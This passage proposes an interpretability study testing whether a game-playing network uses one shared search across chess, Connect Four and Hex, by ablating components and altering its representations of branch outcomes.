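Such a study could begin by finding, for each game separately, the components that carry information from a future move to the present one. The chess positions could involve sacrifices, like those Jenner and colleagues used with Leela. The Connect Four positions could involve moves that create two threats a few plies later, and the Hex positions could involve moves that connect two distant groups however the opponent replies. Researchers would then switch off the components found in chess and test all three games.

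If only chess got worse, the model would have separate mechanisms, though each could still be a search. If all three games got worse, the components might be part of a shared search, or they might do something more basic, such as reading the board or writing the answer in the right format. The researchers would need to check that the model could still list legal moves and find wins in one move. Even if it could, the shared part might only look ahead along a single line of play.

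Evidence for a shared search would have to include the values the model assigns to branches. In each game, researchers could alter the model's representation of the outcome after an opponent's reply and see whether the model chooses a different first move. If the same later components caused the change in chess, Connect Four and Hex, the model would work something like AlphaZero within a single network, with a separate evaluation for each game and a common procedure for comparing the results.
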